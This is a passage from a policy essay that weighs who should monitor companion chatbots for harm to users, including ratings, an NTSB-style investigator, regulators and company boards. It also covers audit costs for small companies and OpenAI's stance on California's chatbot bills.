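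To show that a chatbot had increased dependency, verifiers would also need access to companies' staged rollouts, and SB 813 does not give them that access. Without the comparison group a staged rollout can provide, they could mistake a correlation for an effect. Fathom's own essay makes this mistake when it says heavy use "led to" loneliness in a four-week MIT trial in which participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

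Fathom compares verification to crash-testing. A related proposal would rate companion chatbots as Euro NCAP rates new cars. Euro NCAP, which is backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. It can't ban a car, but buyers pay attention to its ratings. When it published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could ever earn four stars, but a Volvo did within months.

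Public ratings, which parents and app stores might use, could give chatbot companies a similar reason to improve. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is already a simple version. But nobody has shown that a chatbot's score with simulated users predicts what happens to real ones, whereas crash-test dummies have been checked against injuries in real crashes. Chatbots also change more after release than cars do, so a rating could be out of date a week later and would have to lapse whenever the model changed substantially.

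### An investigator for individual cases

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and Congress funds it. It can demand records and testimony. Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

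The NTSB can make recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft. Under a comply-or-explain duty, the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and give reasons for any refusal. Refusals are public, so if another plane crashes for the same reason, people can see who rejected the recommendation.

A similar body for chatbots could have investigated Allan Brooks's case by obtaining the model's version history, any flags raised at the time and the support team's messages. Instead, a former employee had to reconstruct events from a transcript. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure conversation logs could work like a flight recorder, though they warn about privacy.

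However, air crashes are obvious, whereas a chatbot investigator would depend on coroners, doctors and families to notice a possible connection between a chatbot and the harm. It would also be poorly suited to harms that can be detected only across a large population, such as a slight rise in loneliness among millions of people. None of the federal bills that JCOTS lists would create such a body.

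### Comparing the four holders

| Holder | Independence | Access to data | Power to act | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board chartered by the company | Weak, since the company chooses the members and can change the charter | Potentially the fullest, if the charter grants it | Whatever the company grants | The company |
| Licensed private verifier | Moderate if a public body assigns and pays it, weaker if the company does | Set by contract or audit law | Can refuse or withdraw its approval | The licensing agency, and its customers |
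| Health or product-safety regulator | Legally separate, but open to pressure from politicians and industry | Compulsory, if the law provides for it | Can order warnings, changes or withdrawal, if the law allows | The legislature and the courts |
| Public investigator | Strong if its members' terms and budget are secure | Compulsory, but mainly for individual cases | Recommendations that need a public answer | The legislature, and readers of its reports |

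Only a regulator can reliably force a company to act, but creating or expanding one takes time and expertise. A company could set up a board within weeks. A government can also make such a board harder to ignore, as California and Delaware did when they made the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a condition of the company's reorganisation. The states could also have made sharing data on users' mental health a condition.

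### The cost to small companies

Outside audits would be a heavier burden for small companies. If an audit cost $300,000, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.06% of its revenue on it, while one with $3 million would spend 10%. When the California Assembly considered AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised concerns about the cost of audits. A California Chamber of Commerce representative testified that registering auditors was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging their work, according to Citizen Portal. In the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition called SB 1119 a step in the right direction but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

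SB 1119 now exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032, but small companies can make risky products. Fathom counts 337 active companion apps, and nearly all of them probably fall below that threshold. Character.AI, which several families have sued, very likely does too. A threshold based on how many children use a product would match the risk more closely. Small companies could also keep a log of model changes and report known deaths, which would cost them much less than an audit.

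### Who would influence the monitor?

Regulators and verifiers can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. Public bodies also face this risk. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from fees paid by drug companies, and the NTSB lets manufacturers take part in its investigations because it needs their expertise. But a company that hires a verifier can switch to a more lenient one, which drug companies and manufacturers cannot do with these agencies.

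Companies can also shape the rules before a monitor exists. OpenAI endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 1119 in September 2026, after the legislature had passed them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because AI had advanced so quickly. He would prefer federal rules for independent assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information.

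Critics are less trusting of OpenAI's support for regulation. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* notes that OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto SB 1047, an earlier California bill that included outside audits and incident reports for the most advanced models. It acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, making the rules. OpenAI's support could be sincere and still favour laws it finds acceptable. SB 813 is voluntary, and SB 1119 will let OpenAI write the summary that the attorney general reads.

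OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 supports independent audits, risk assessments and government oversight to protect young people. It also supports overriding state laws on the risks of the most advanced models once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, though it describes those risks mainly as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI proposes no audits or incident reports for psychological harm to adults such as Allan Brooks and Sophie Rottenberg.
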